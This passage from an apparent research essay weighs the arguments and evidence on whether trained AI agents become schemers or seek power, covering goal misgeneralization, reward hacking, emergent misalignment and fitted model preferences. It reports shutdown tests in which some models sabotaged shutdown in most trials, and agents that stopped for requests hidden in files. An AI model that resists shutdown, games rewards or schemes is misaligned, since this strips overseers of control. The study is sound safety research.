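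Carlsmith defended the hazy argument differently, using another version of the Bob example. This time Bob is in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian. Last week he could also have gone to one of 1,000 cinemas, but he went to one of 100 golf courses. Learning that he likes golf shouldn't make us confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, Carlsmith thought that it had been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had the evidence, and that the discovery that networks don't overfit is evidence about scheming only if the same bias works against both.

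This is a fair defence of taking scheming seriously at the outset, but it doesn't establish how much weight scheming should get. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely and 33% if every cuisine is, and the hazy argument gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

Belrose and Pope propose two biases that would work against scheming. They write that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its conduct drastically when subtle cues reveal that it could escape. They also liken deep networks to collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Both suggestions are testable, but training that produces a capable coding agent has already overcome these biases at least in part, because such an agent has to respond to a single wrong character in a file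 and carry out long plans.

The parallel has a more serious weakness. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples of the same kind as the training data, and a schemer would pass that test because it would collect coins in new levels too, as long as it thought doing so served its goal. Carlsmith made a similar point when he asked in what sense a schemer behaves differently on training and test data, given that it pursues the same goal on both. Good test scores are strong evidence against a uniform draw over functions, but they don't distinguish a schemer from a model whose goal is just to collect coins.

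For this reason, the failure of the counting argument doesn't imply Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Anyone who relied on the strict counting argument should give it up. How far they should then lower their estimate of the chance of scheming depends on how inductive biases affect goals, and on other arguments that don't use counting.

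### Whether there are goals to count

Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count, even if one accepts some form of the indifference principle. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying it only to variables that explain the others. If a network had a separate "goal slot", and the rest of the network computed how to achieve whatever goal was in it, the goal would explain the behaviour, and Huemer's rule might permit a uniform distribution over goals.

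Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces networks with a general engine that can serve any goal. Such an engine has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by joining reusable parts. Belrose and Pope think a network instead learns many habits triggered by particular situations, and that a goal is our summary of the pattern in those habits.

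Even an explicit objective might not direct an agent the way the counting argument assumes. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital that uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a classifier to choose the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the hospital generated vastly more plans, they expect the system would start to choose odd ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as instructing staff to clean the operating room forever. They see no reason for it to choose a plan to blackmail the administrator into cancelling surgery, although this would also prevent lawsuits.

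The example shows that an internal score needn't lead to coherent plans in the outside world. But it depends on a classifier that learned from past medical plans. A system whose training rewarded long projects in varied settings would be more likely to learn a score that tracks real outcomes. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that a model's goals will be "messy" and hard to separate from its abilities, and he treats this as a difficulty for stories in which training turns a model into a schemer by changing only its goal.

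### A two-parameter network

If parameter settings are the right thing to count, we need to know how much of the parameter space each behaviour occupies and whether gradient training finds behaviours in those proportions. We can work this out by hand for a network with two parameters, w and b. Its input x is either 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Both parameters start at random values between −1 and 1. The only training example pairs input 0 with output 1, and we want to know what the trained network will output for input 1.

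| What we count or run | Probability of output 1 for input 1 |
|---|---|
| The two functions that fit the example, equally weighted | 50% |
| All parameter settings that fit the example, equally weighted | 75% |
| Gradient training in tiny steps, stopped at the first success | 62.5% |
| Gradient training continued for long enough | 100% |

The second figure is higher than the first because the two outputs share the parameter b. Fitting the example requires b to be positive, which makes w + b more likely to be positive.

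The third figure is lower because training stops as soon as b is positive. Gradient steps change only b, since w has no effect on the output when the input is 0. Half of the networks start with a positive b and are already correct, and 75% of these give 1 for input 1. In the other half, training raises b to just above zero, so the output for input 1 depends on whether w is positive, which is true half the time. If training continues in order to make the network more confident, b eventually exceeds 1 and outweighs any w.

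Parameter volume, the share of parameter settings that implement a behaviour, is therefore a different quantity from the chance that training finds that behaviour. Finding out how close the two are in real networks requires experiments.

### Random sampling compared with gradient training

Valle Pérez and colleagues first measured how unequal the volumes are. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and recorded which function each one produced.

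Some functions appeared far more often than others. The rth most frequent function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one appeared about 1% of the time. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Only the upper part of that range could be confirmed, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. The frequent functions were all simple, in that their lists of outputs were highly compressible by a standard measure. The network generalised poorly when the function to be learned was complex.

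The team then compared random sampling with training on the same small network. They used two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient training, because plain SGD failed to learn the task. Training found a given function with roughly the same probability as random sampling from the settings that fit the data, with some scatter. The team called this promising evidence that needed much further work.

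In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made that comparison on a larger scale. In the main experiment, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it a million times from different random starting points, stopped each run when the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 other images. They counted two runs as finding the same function if all 100 answers agreed, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰.

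They drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of a random network exactly when its layers are infinitely wide. Drawing random settings of such a network until one fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long.

The two methods found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. A given function's probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Gradient training did slightly worse than random sampling, misclassifying 1.88% of the test images on average compared with 1.61%. A uniform draw over functions would misclassify about half of them.

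The team found similar agreement with other variants of SGD, with networks that recognise clothing in images, and with a network that classifies film reviews. They concluded that the main bias towards functions that generalise comes from how parameters map to functions, and that SGD adds smaller effects. This supports Hubinger's reply about what to count. It also undermines the idea that some special property of SGD lets it avoid countless bad networks, because random sampling finds nearly the same good ones.

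The smaller effects aren't always negligible. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from a mathematical approximation to gradient descent that assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. About a third of the real training runs ended in functions that the approximation never produced. The researchers suspect that training rarely finds the functions with many errors, but they couldn't measure how rarely, because a million runs provide little information about anything much rarer than one in a million.

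### What "simple" means

The mathematical argument behind these experiments uses Kolmogorov complexity, the same shortest-program length that can serve to weight reward functions by simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a bound according to which the probability of an output x under random inputs is at most

2^(−aK(x) + b)

where K(x) approximates the complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. The bound means that complex functions can't be common. It doesn't imply that every simple function is common, and since nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, the experiments use substitutes such as compressed length.

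Belrose agrees that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense but would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. This matters for schemers because the argument about saved bits uses a programmer's notion of simplicity, and a goal that is short to write in code may not occupy much parameter volume. The experiments used classifiers with outputs of 0 and 1, so they don't show which goals are simple for a network that acts over many steps.

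Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, describes how fast the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed error ε gets smaller, without relying on program length. If a network has one parameter w and its error is w², the settings with an error below ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). If the error is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 10⁻⁸, the second interval is 100 times as wide, although both networks have zero error at w = 0. In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a solution with a lower λ takes up more volume relative to one with a higher λ as ε gets smaller.

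With n training examples, the settings to compare are roughly those with an average error below 1/n. When two perfect solutions have λ values that differ by 1, random sampling is about n times more likely to pick the one with the lower λ, or 10,000 times for 10,000 examples. If a schemer and an honest model fit the data equally well, a difference in λ could determine which one results. The formula holds for random sampling with a lot of data, but gradient training may get stuck at a solution with a higher λ because it never comes near the one with the lower λ.

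### From classifiers to agents

Classifiers like those that Mingard and colleagues trained start from random parameters and learn from a fixed set of examples. In the later stages of training, language-model agents instead learn by reinforcement learning, which starts from a pretrained network and doesn't use a fixed set of examples. The parameter settings near that network therefore matter most. In the two-parameter example, if pretraining has left w at −0.9 and b at −0.5, training that stops at the first success always ends at a setting that gives output 0 for input 1, although 75% of all suitable settings give output 1.

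The training examples also change as an agent learns, because it receives rewards only for what it tries. Two runs that begin with slightly different habits may end up fitting different data. The volume of parameter settings that fit "the training data" then depends on the run, so no one could calculate a single value for it in advance.

Belrose and Pope describe a connection that still holds after some of these changes. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities resembles updating a prior, with the original model as the prior and reward as the evidence. A forecaster would then want to know how often the pretrained model already behaves like a schemer, and how much the reward for that behaviour differs from the reward for the alternatives. Hubinger has said he thinks pretraining alone is unlikely to produce deceptive models of this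 kind, and that he worries mostly about later training.

The order in which a model learns things can also matter, and Carlsmith gives two arguments for expecting scheming based on this. In the first, a model acquires a long-term goal early because pursuing it happens to earn reward. Later, when the model understands its training, it starts trying to earn reward in order to protect that goal. In the second, the model understands its training but has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. Training then changes the goal to the nearest one that earns more, and since so many goals lead to scheming, the nearest may be one of them.

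The second argument still relies on a count, but of the goals near a particular model. It also requires the model to shift to a long-term goal through tiny steps that each improve the reward. A model halfway through that shift may not yet earn more reward from it, in which case gradient training would not push it further in that direction. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection but can't rule out the transition. The first argument depends on which goals training instils early and whether further training removes them. It needs no such transition and hardly depends on the count.

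### Measurements that would give a probability

The evidence suggests writing the odds of a schemer as a product of two ratios:

odds = (Vₛ / Vₙ) × (qₛ / qₙ)

Vₛ and Vₙ are the volumes of parameter space, near the starting network, occupied by schemers and non-schemers that perform equally well in training. qₛ and qₙ are how often training reaches each kind of model, divided by that kind's volume. The strict argument replaces Vₛ/Vₙ with a count of goals and sets qₛ/qₙ to 1.

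Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that the second ratio may be roughly between 0.1 and 10 for common functions in small classifiers. If schemers had ten times the volume of non-schemers, a ratio in that range would put the probability of a schemer between 50% and 99%. If they had a thousandth of the volume, the probability would be between 0.01% and 1%. Measuring volume would therefore be worthwhile even without a complete theory of SGD.

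Researchers could estimate the volume around a trained network by measuring how far they can move its parameters in random directions before its behaviour changes. Small errors in these distances become enormous errors in volume, because the volume of a d-dimensional region grows with its radius to the power d. For a network with a million parameters, overestimating the radius by 1% in every direction inflates the volume by a factor of more than 10⁴³⁰⁰. Comparing the volumes for two kinds of model would be useful only if most of the error were common to both and cancelled out.

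To make the comparison, researchers could train one model to pursue a hidden goal and another to do the same tasks without one, then continue ordinary training on both and see which changes first. Like the poisoned classifiers, a model deliberately trained to scheme would prove only that such networks exist. The volume of parameter space it occupies and its stability under further training would give some evidence of how easily training might produce one without that deliberate effort.

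The second ratio requires many independent training runs, which is practical for small agents. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a pretrained starting point, with reinforcement learning and at several sizes to find out whether volume and training still agree as the systems become more like those that companies deploy. Frequencies also check the product directly. If 300 runs produced no schemers, a true rate above 1% would be unlikely, since a rate of exactly 1% would give that result less than 5% of the time. If the test recognised only half of all schemers, the same result would rule out only rates above about 2%.

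## What objectives trained agents have acquired

Experiments with classifiers show which functions training tends to find, but not what an agent will pursue when its situation changes. To learn that, researchers train agents on rewards that fit more than one objective, then test them in situations where those objectives require different behaviour. The results so far are less scattered than they would be if training picked at random among the objectives that fit, but the agents don't always pursue the objective their designers intended.

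### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the CoinRun experiment that Krakovna and Kramar later used as an illustration. The agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave any, so the reward was correct throughout. The standard training run lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end.

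When the researchers put the coin in random places in new levels, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin.

In further runs, they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and a larger share helped more. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

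Variety in training didn't always work so quickly. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes like the one in Turner's cheese example, the agents kept using the top right corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### What a uniform draw would have predicted

Turner used the cheese maze to argue that a uniform draw from the compatible goals predicts behavior poorly, and CoinRun supports his argument. Suppose a new level has 50 places where the agent could stop, including the coin and the end. If their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, a patient agent has a 2% chance of heading for the end and the same chance of heading for the coin.

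If reward functions were drawn uniformly, adding 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins (2% of 100,000) would limit the rewards only in those levels. But in the experiment, a small share of such levels changed what agents did in levels they had never seen.

A more generous comparison is an equal-chance draw between only two goals, the coin and the end of the level. Five independent training runs would then all produce the same goal only one time in 16, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across random seeds. Training seems to have strongly favoured the end of the level, but not completely, since even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

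### Which substitutes agents learn

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn easier substitutes for the intended objective, which either depend on simpler features or give the agent more frequent feedback. Their other experiments fit this expectation.

In one experiment, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

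*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why such training doesn't determine which objective an agent acquires. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up slightly too early but still opens chests. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it can't use. Training on levels like the first therefore does little to discourage valuing keys for their own sake. An agent can come to value a resource this way because the resource was useful in training. This explanation doesn't depend on how many possible goals the resource would serve.

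In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so the reward can't explain this preference, which must have come from the network, the way it receives images or the training method. Someone who knew that such networks pick up colour more easily than shape could have predicted the result, but knowing the reward alone would not have been enough.

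### Behaviour and internal scores

The CoinRun agents also provide evidence on whether a learned objective resembles a reward function. Their training uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic is much more like a reward function than the actor is, because it scores situations.

Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's scores on 950 images. Scores were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest scores just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through in all 114 cases where it got that far. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's scores would have expected it to stop at the wall.

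A reward function that gives one point for every step to the right would still fit what the agent did. Turner objects that such descriptions don't help predict behaviour, but the objection is weaker here, because "move right" correctly predicted what the agent did at the permeable wall and "move to the wall" did not.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether an agent's behavior is well described by a goal. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid: an agent is trying to reach a particular square, with all squares equally likely in advance, or a device is reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths by rule rather than by training networks, so the results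 show that the test can distinguish such paths, but not that trained agents usually pass it. They also say the test quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

None of this shows that the agents acquired reward itself as an objective. The CoinRun network receives only the screen as input, so it has no record of its rewards to act on, as in the policy-gradient example.

### A correct reward that taught the wrong rule

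The CoinRun agents learned without pretraining. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created the same kind of ambiguity for language models that already knew a good deal of mathematics. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into questions with four options and used Group Relative Policy Optimization to train ten models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training and in a random position in the control version. They tested all the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

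| Model | Position of correct answer in training | Test accuracy | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Random | About 67% | About 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Always A | About 26% | About 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

If a model's answers to new questions were drawn uniformly from all possible assignments of letters, it would choose A about 25% of the time and get about 25% of the answers right. The two models in the table instead chose A almost every time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, although always choosing A would have earned them the same reward. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to choose A.

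Some of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics. One model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A second language model, acting as a judge, found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of the answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 6% in the control version. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this pattern in 19%.

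The order of training probably made the shortcut easier to learn. Mishra and colleagues first rewarded models for giving only a letter, then for giving an answer followed by reasoning, and finally for reasoning before answering. The models could therefore learn to choose A in the first two stages, when their written reasoning could not affect the choice.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model also tended to choose option A outside mathematics. It did so 77% of the time on 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 27% for the control version. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to choose by position rather than to prefer violence. After 200 further training steps with the answers in random positions,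 it still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. The test about killing used a single question, and most of the larger models hardly ever gave the harmful answer.

The power-seeking theorems require an objective that ranks states of the world. A habit of choosing option A ranks the model's own outputs instead, so it gives the model no reason to stay switched on. A model can therefore depart badly from its developers' intentions without acquiring an objective that the theorems apply to.

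### Narrow training with broad effects

In these experiments the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In reward hacking, the agent can earn the reward through behaviour that developers don't want. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on it, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly in the new situation.

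The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking partly to compression, in which a reward model or an automatic checker reduces many human values to a single score. It also describes reward hacking as highly generalisable. This matters for forecasts because a model that learns to cheat on tests might learn only that trick or something broader about how to behave. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, addresses this question. Its title refers to broad misconduct that develops out of reward hacking in the kind of training a company uses for its own models.

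Emergent misalignment is broad misalignment that appears after narrow training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers in a general evaluation from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried to reverse the change using a pattern of internal activity that they had found to correspond to honesty in the original model. Strengthening this pattern in the misaligned model raised its honesty score to 75–79%, depending on the method, and cut its misaligned rate to 21–24%. The fine-tuned model evidently still represented honesty in much the same way as before. Narrow training seems to have changed how the model used an existing feature instead of building new values from nothing.

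*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also points to the influence of the starting model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. If many different solutions had been equally easy to reach, changing the schedule should have produced more variety.

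Both studies trained models on chosen examples, so they show what a small amount of data can bring out in a pretrained model, but not how often ordinary reinforcement learning would do the same.

### Evidence that language models have consistent preferences

Another way to study learned objectives is to ask a finished model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one outcome from each pair. The researchers then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of preferring x to y is

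Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Utility functions fitted to the models' choices predicted those choices better in larger models. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random within each pair would have produced cycles in a quarter of the sets. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

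Mazeika and colleagues also found signs that models value some things as means to others. They described 20 situations, each with two starting states that could lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models valued the starting states roughly in line with the endings they were likely to produce. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

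Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models got larger. They suggest that the models learned similar values from overlapping pretraining data. This similarity is evidence against a random draw, because two independent random utility functions over 500 outcomes would be almost uncorrelated. Consistency alone isn't, since an agent with a random utility function would also have no cycles in its preferences.

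### Neutral answers, contexts and several orderings

The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about lives in the same 11 countries, once on a four-point scale that required a preference and once on a five-point scale with a neutral option. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

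This seriously weakens the claim that the model has a settled exchange rate between nationalities. It is weaker evidence about preferences between outcomes that differ more, such as a cured disease and a nuclear war. Mazeika and colleagues had also warned that a model might deny such preferences if asked outright, and it is hard to tell from answers alone whether "no preference" reflects indifference or a trained reply.

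The task a model is doing when it is asked a question can also affect its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The rankings of 50 outcomes were very similar across these contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was about two and a half times the smallest.

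Some of the changes concerned choices that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. Of the five models, it was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least, so more capable models don't obviously have steadier preferences. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the reader expects. A person ghostwriting a video script might also argue for things they don't believe.

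Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, questioned whether a single ranking with some noise can describe a model's preferences. If it could, and the noise were the same for every item, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Seven open-weight models broke this rule significantly in nearly all the tests. In a set of moral dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

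Their test doesn't rule out the function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that function lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 9, ½ and ½. A model that follows this single ranking picks y over z 84% of the time but x over z only 74% of the time, which breaks the rule. But no choice of variances can produce a cycle like the one with the athlete.

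Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. They take this to mean that a model holds several sets of values, perhaps because its training text came from people who disagreed. But one model needed about four rankings to predict its answers about which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. That question has a correct answer, so several rankings can also be a sign of patchy knowledge.

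Other work casts doubt on how far models converge. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open-weight models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model was consistent, but the models agreed little with one another. Shared pretraining data may lead models to agree that saving lives is better than losing money, while their everyday tastes still differ. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies even within a single model when it was asked in different ways what things are worth, although it notes that people are inconsistent too.

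These results suggest that learned objectives partly resemble reward functions. Large language models rank very different outcomes in a fairly stable order, which is enough to predict many of their stated choices. But their rankings of similar outcomes, and the rates at which they would trade one for another, change with the task. The theorems assume a single function that applies everywhere, and the evidence for that is weakest in the close trade-offs where an agent would have to weigh its own continued operation against an instruction. These studies all record what models say they prefer, which may differ from what they do during a long task.

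### From simple agents to capable ones

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts that goals misgeneralise but argues that the examples show too little. Many involve very simple systems, and he expects the range of errors to narrow as systems become more capable and meet more varied situations, as it does in people. He writes that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests.

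The position experiment partly supports him. The larger Qwen2.5 models ignored a shortcut that smaller ones relied on, and varied training also helped in CoinRun. But the same experiment undermines the inference from understanding to behaviour, because some models worked out the right answer and could explain the mistake, yet still chose the wrong answer.

Participants in an online debate extended the dispute about overfitting to CoinRun. One pointed out that agents learned to look for coins when 2% of the coins in training were out of place, even though astronomically many strange rules also fit that training set. Another replied that for an aim as complex as deferring to people, unwanted rules would greatly outnumber wanted ones even if we weight rules by how readily networks learn them. Supporting this reply requires evidence about how readily networks learn different rules. CoinRun provides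 some evidence for one simple aim, and what the agents learned there depended on whether the training levels separated the coin from the end of the level.

The same reasoning applies to an agent rewarded for completing long software projects. It might learn to finish the project, to satisfy the automatic checks, to do what the user would approve of, or to keep working until something stops it. If no one ever interrupted the agent in training, all four objectives could earn the same reward, but they differ in how the agent would respond to an interruption. Giving each a probability of one quarter would again mistakenly assume a uniform draw, and assuming that the agent learned to do what the user approves of would repeat the mistake of the designers who expected their agent to pursue the coin. Developers can instead interrupt the agent in some training runs, as Langosco and colleagues moved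 some of the coins, and then test whether it also stops in kinds of project it has never seen.

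## Whether trained agents seek power, and whether the theorems explain it

Several teams have tested whether trained language models stop when told to, and some models didn't. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this behaviour to instrumental convergence, the idea that most possible goals favour actions such as resisting shutdown. But an agent can resist shutdown for other reasons.

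An agent might resist shutdown for more ordinary reasons. It may work out that it can't finish its task once it is off. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks so often that the agent carries on out of habit. It may imitate texts about machines that resist being shut down. Or it may not understand that the instruction to stop overrides its other instructions.

### How often agents refuse to stop

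In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem, and partway through the list it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

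Resistance is much rarer in tests that resemble ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The recordings covered 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 50 from Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and 50 real conversations between developers and coding agents. Six versions of the request, each inserted at ten positions in every recording, made 63,000 trials across the seven models. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

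An agent failed to comply if it refused, asked for a delay or carried on working. This happened in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

The agents may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for the developer conversations, close to the same models' average of 0.81 for real deployment transcripts. The low rate in the developer conversations is therefore harder to explain by the agents recognising a test, though an agent may notice things that these models missed.

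### Unclear instructions

Palisade's results depended heavily on wording. Thorstad reports that when the researchers told the models in advance to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they explained that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when they said that the instruction took priority over every other instruction.

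In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 attempts at each of several versions of the test.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems; the shutdown message came as a surprise | 7% |
| That a shutdown message might appear and it must comply | 84% |
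| That complying took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% comes from a strict definition. A model complied only if its next action was to run the command that triggered shutdown, so saving its answers first counted as a failure. Palisade's definition was more lenient, counting only successful sabotage. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) is more lenient still, since an agent that resists for a while but shuts down later doesn't count as resisting. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness of its definition.

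Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion. In 33% of its failures in the first version and 89% of its fewer failures in the second, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player assumes the voice is part of the puzzle. A reader thought the instructions were clear enough, because a student told to let someone take their pen during a quiz wouldn't hide it.

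The last two versions are the most informative about whether Gemini wants to survive. Gemini complied every time when it expected to be wiped and every time when it had no unfinished work. After 1,000 successes in a row, a true failure rate above 0.3% in those versions is unlikely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that Gemini could still have a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override.

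Thorstad cites this work as a reason not to infer much from Palisade's study. He also notes that the maths test involved no significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that the persistent resistance came mostly from Grok 4. His case against forecasts of catastrophe is strong. But the DeepMind team tested its clearer instructions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, so its results don't explain why Grok 4 resisted through two rounds of clarification.

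An agent may also have good reason to distrust a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues first tested the same requests without the signature check. They also hid requests, again without the check, in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent should ignore requests hidden this way.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
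|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

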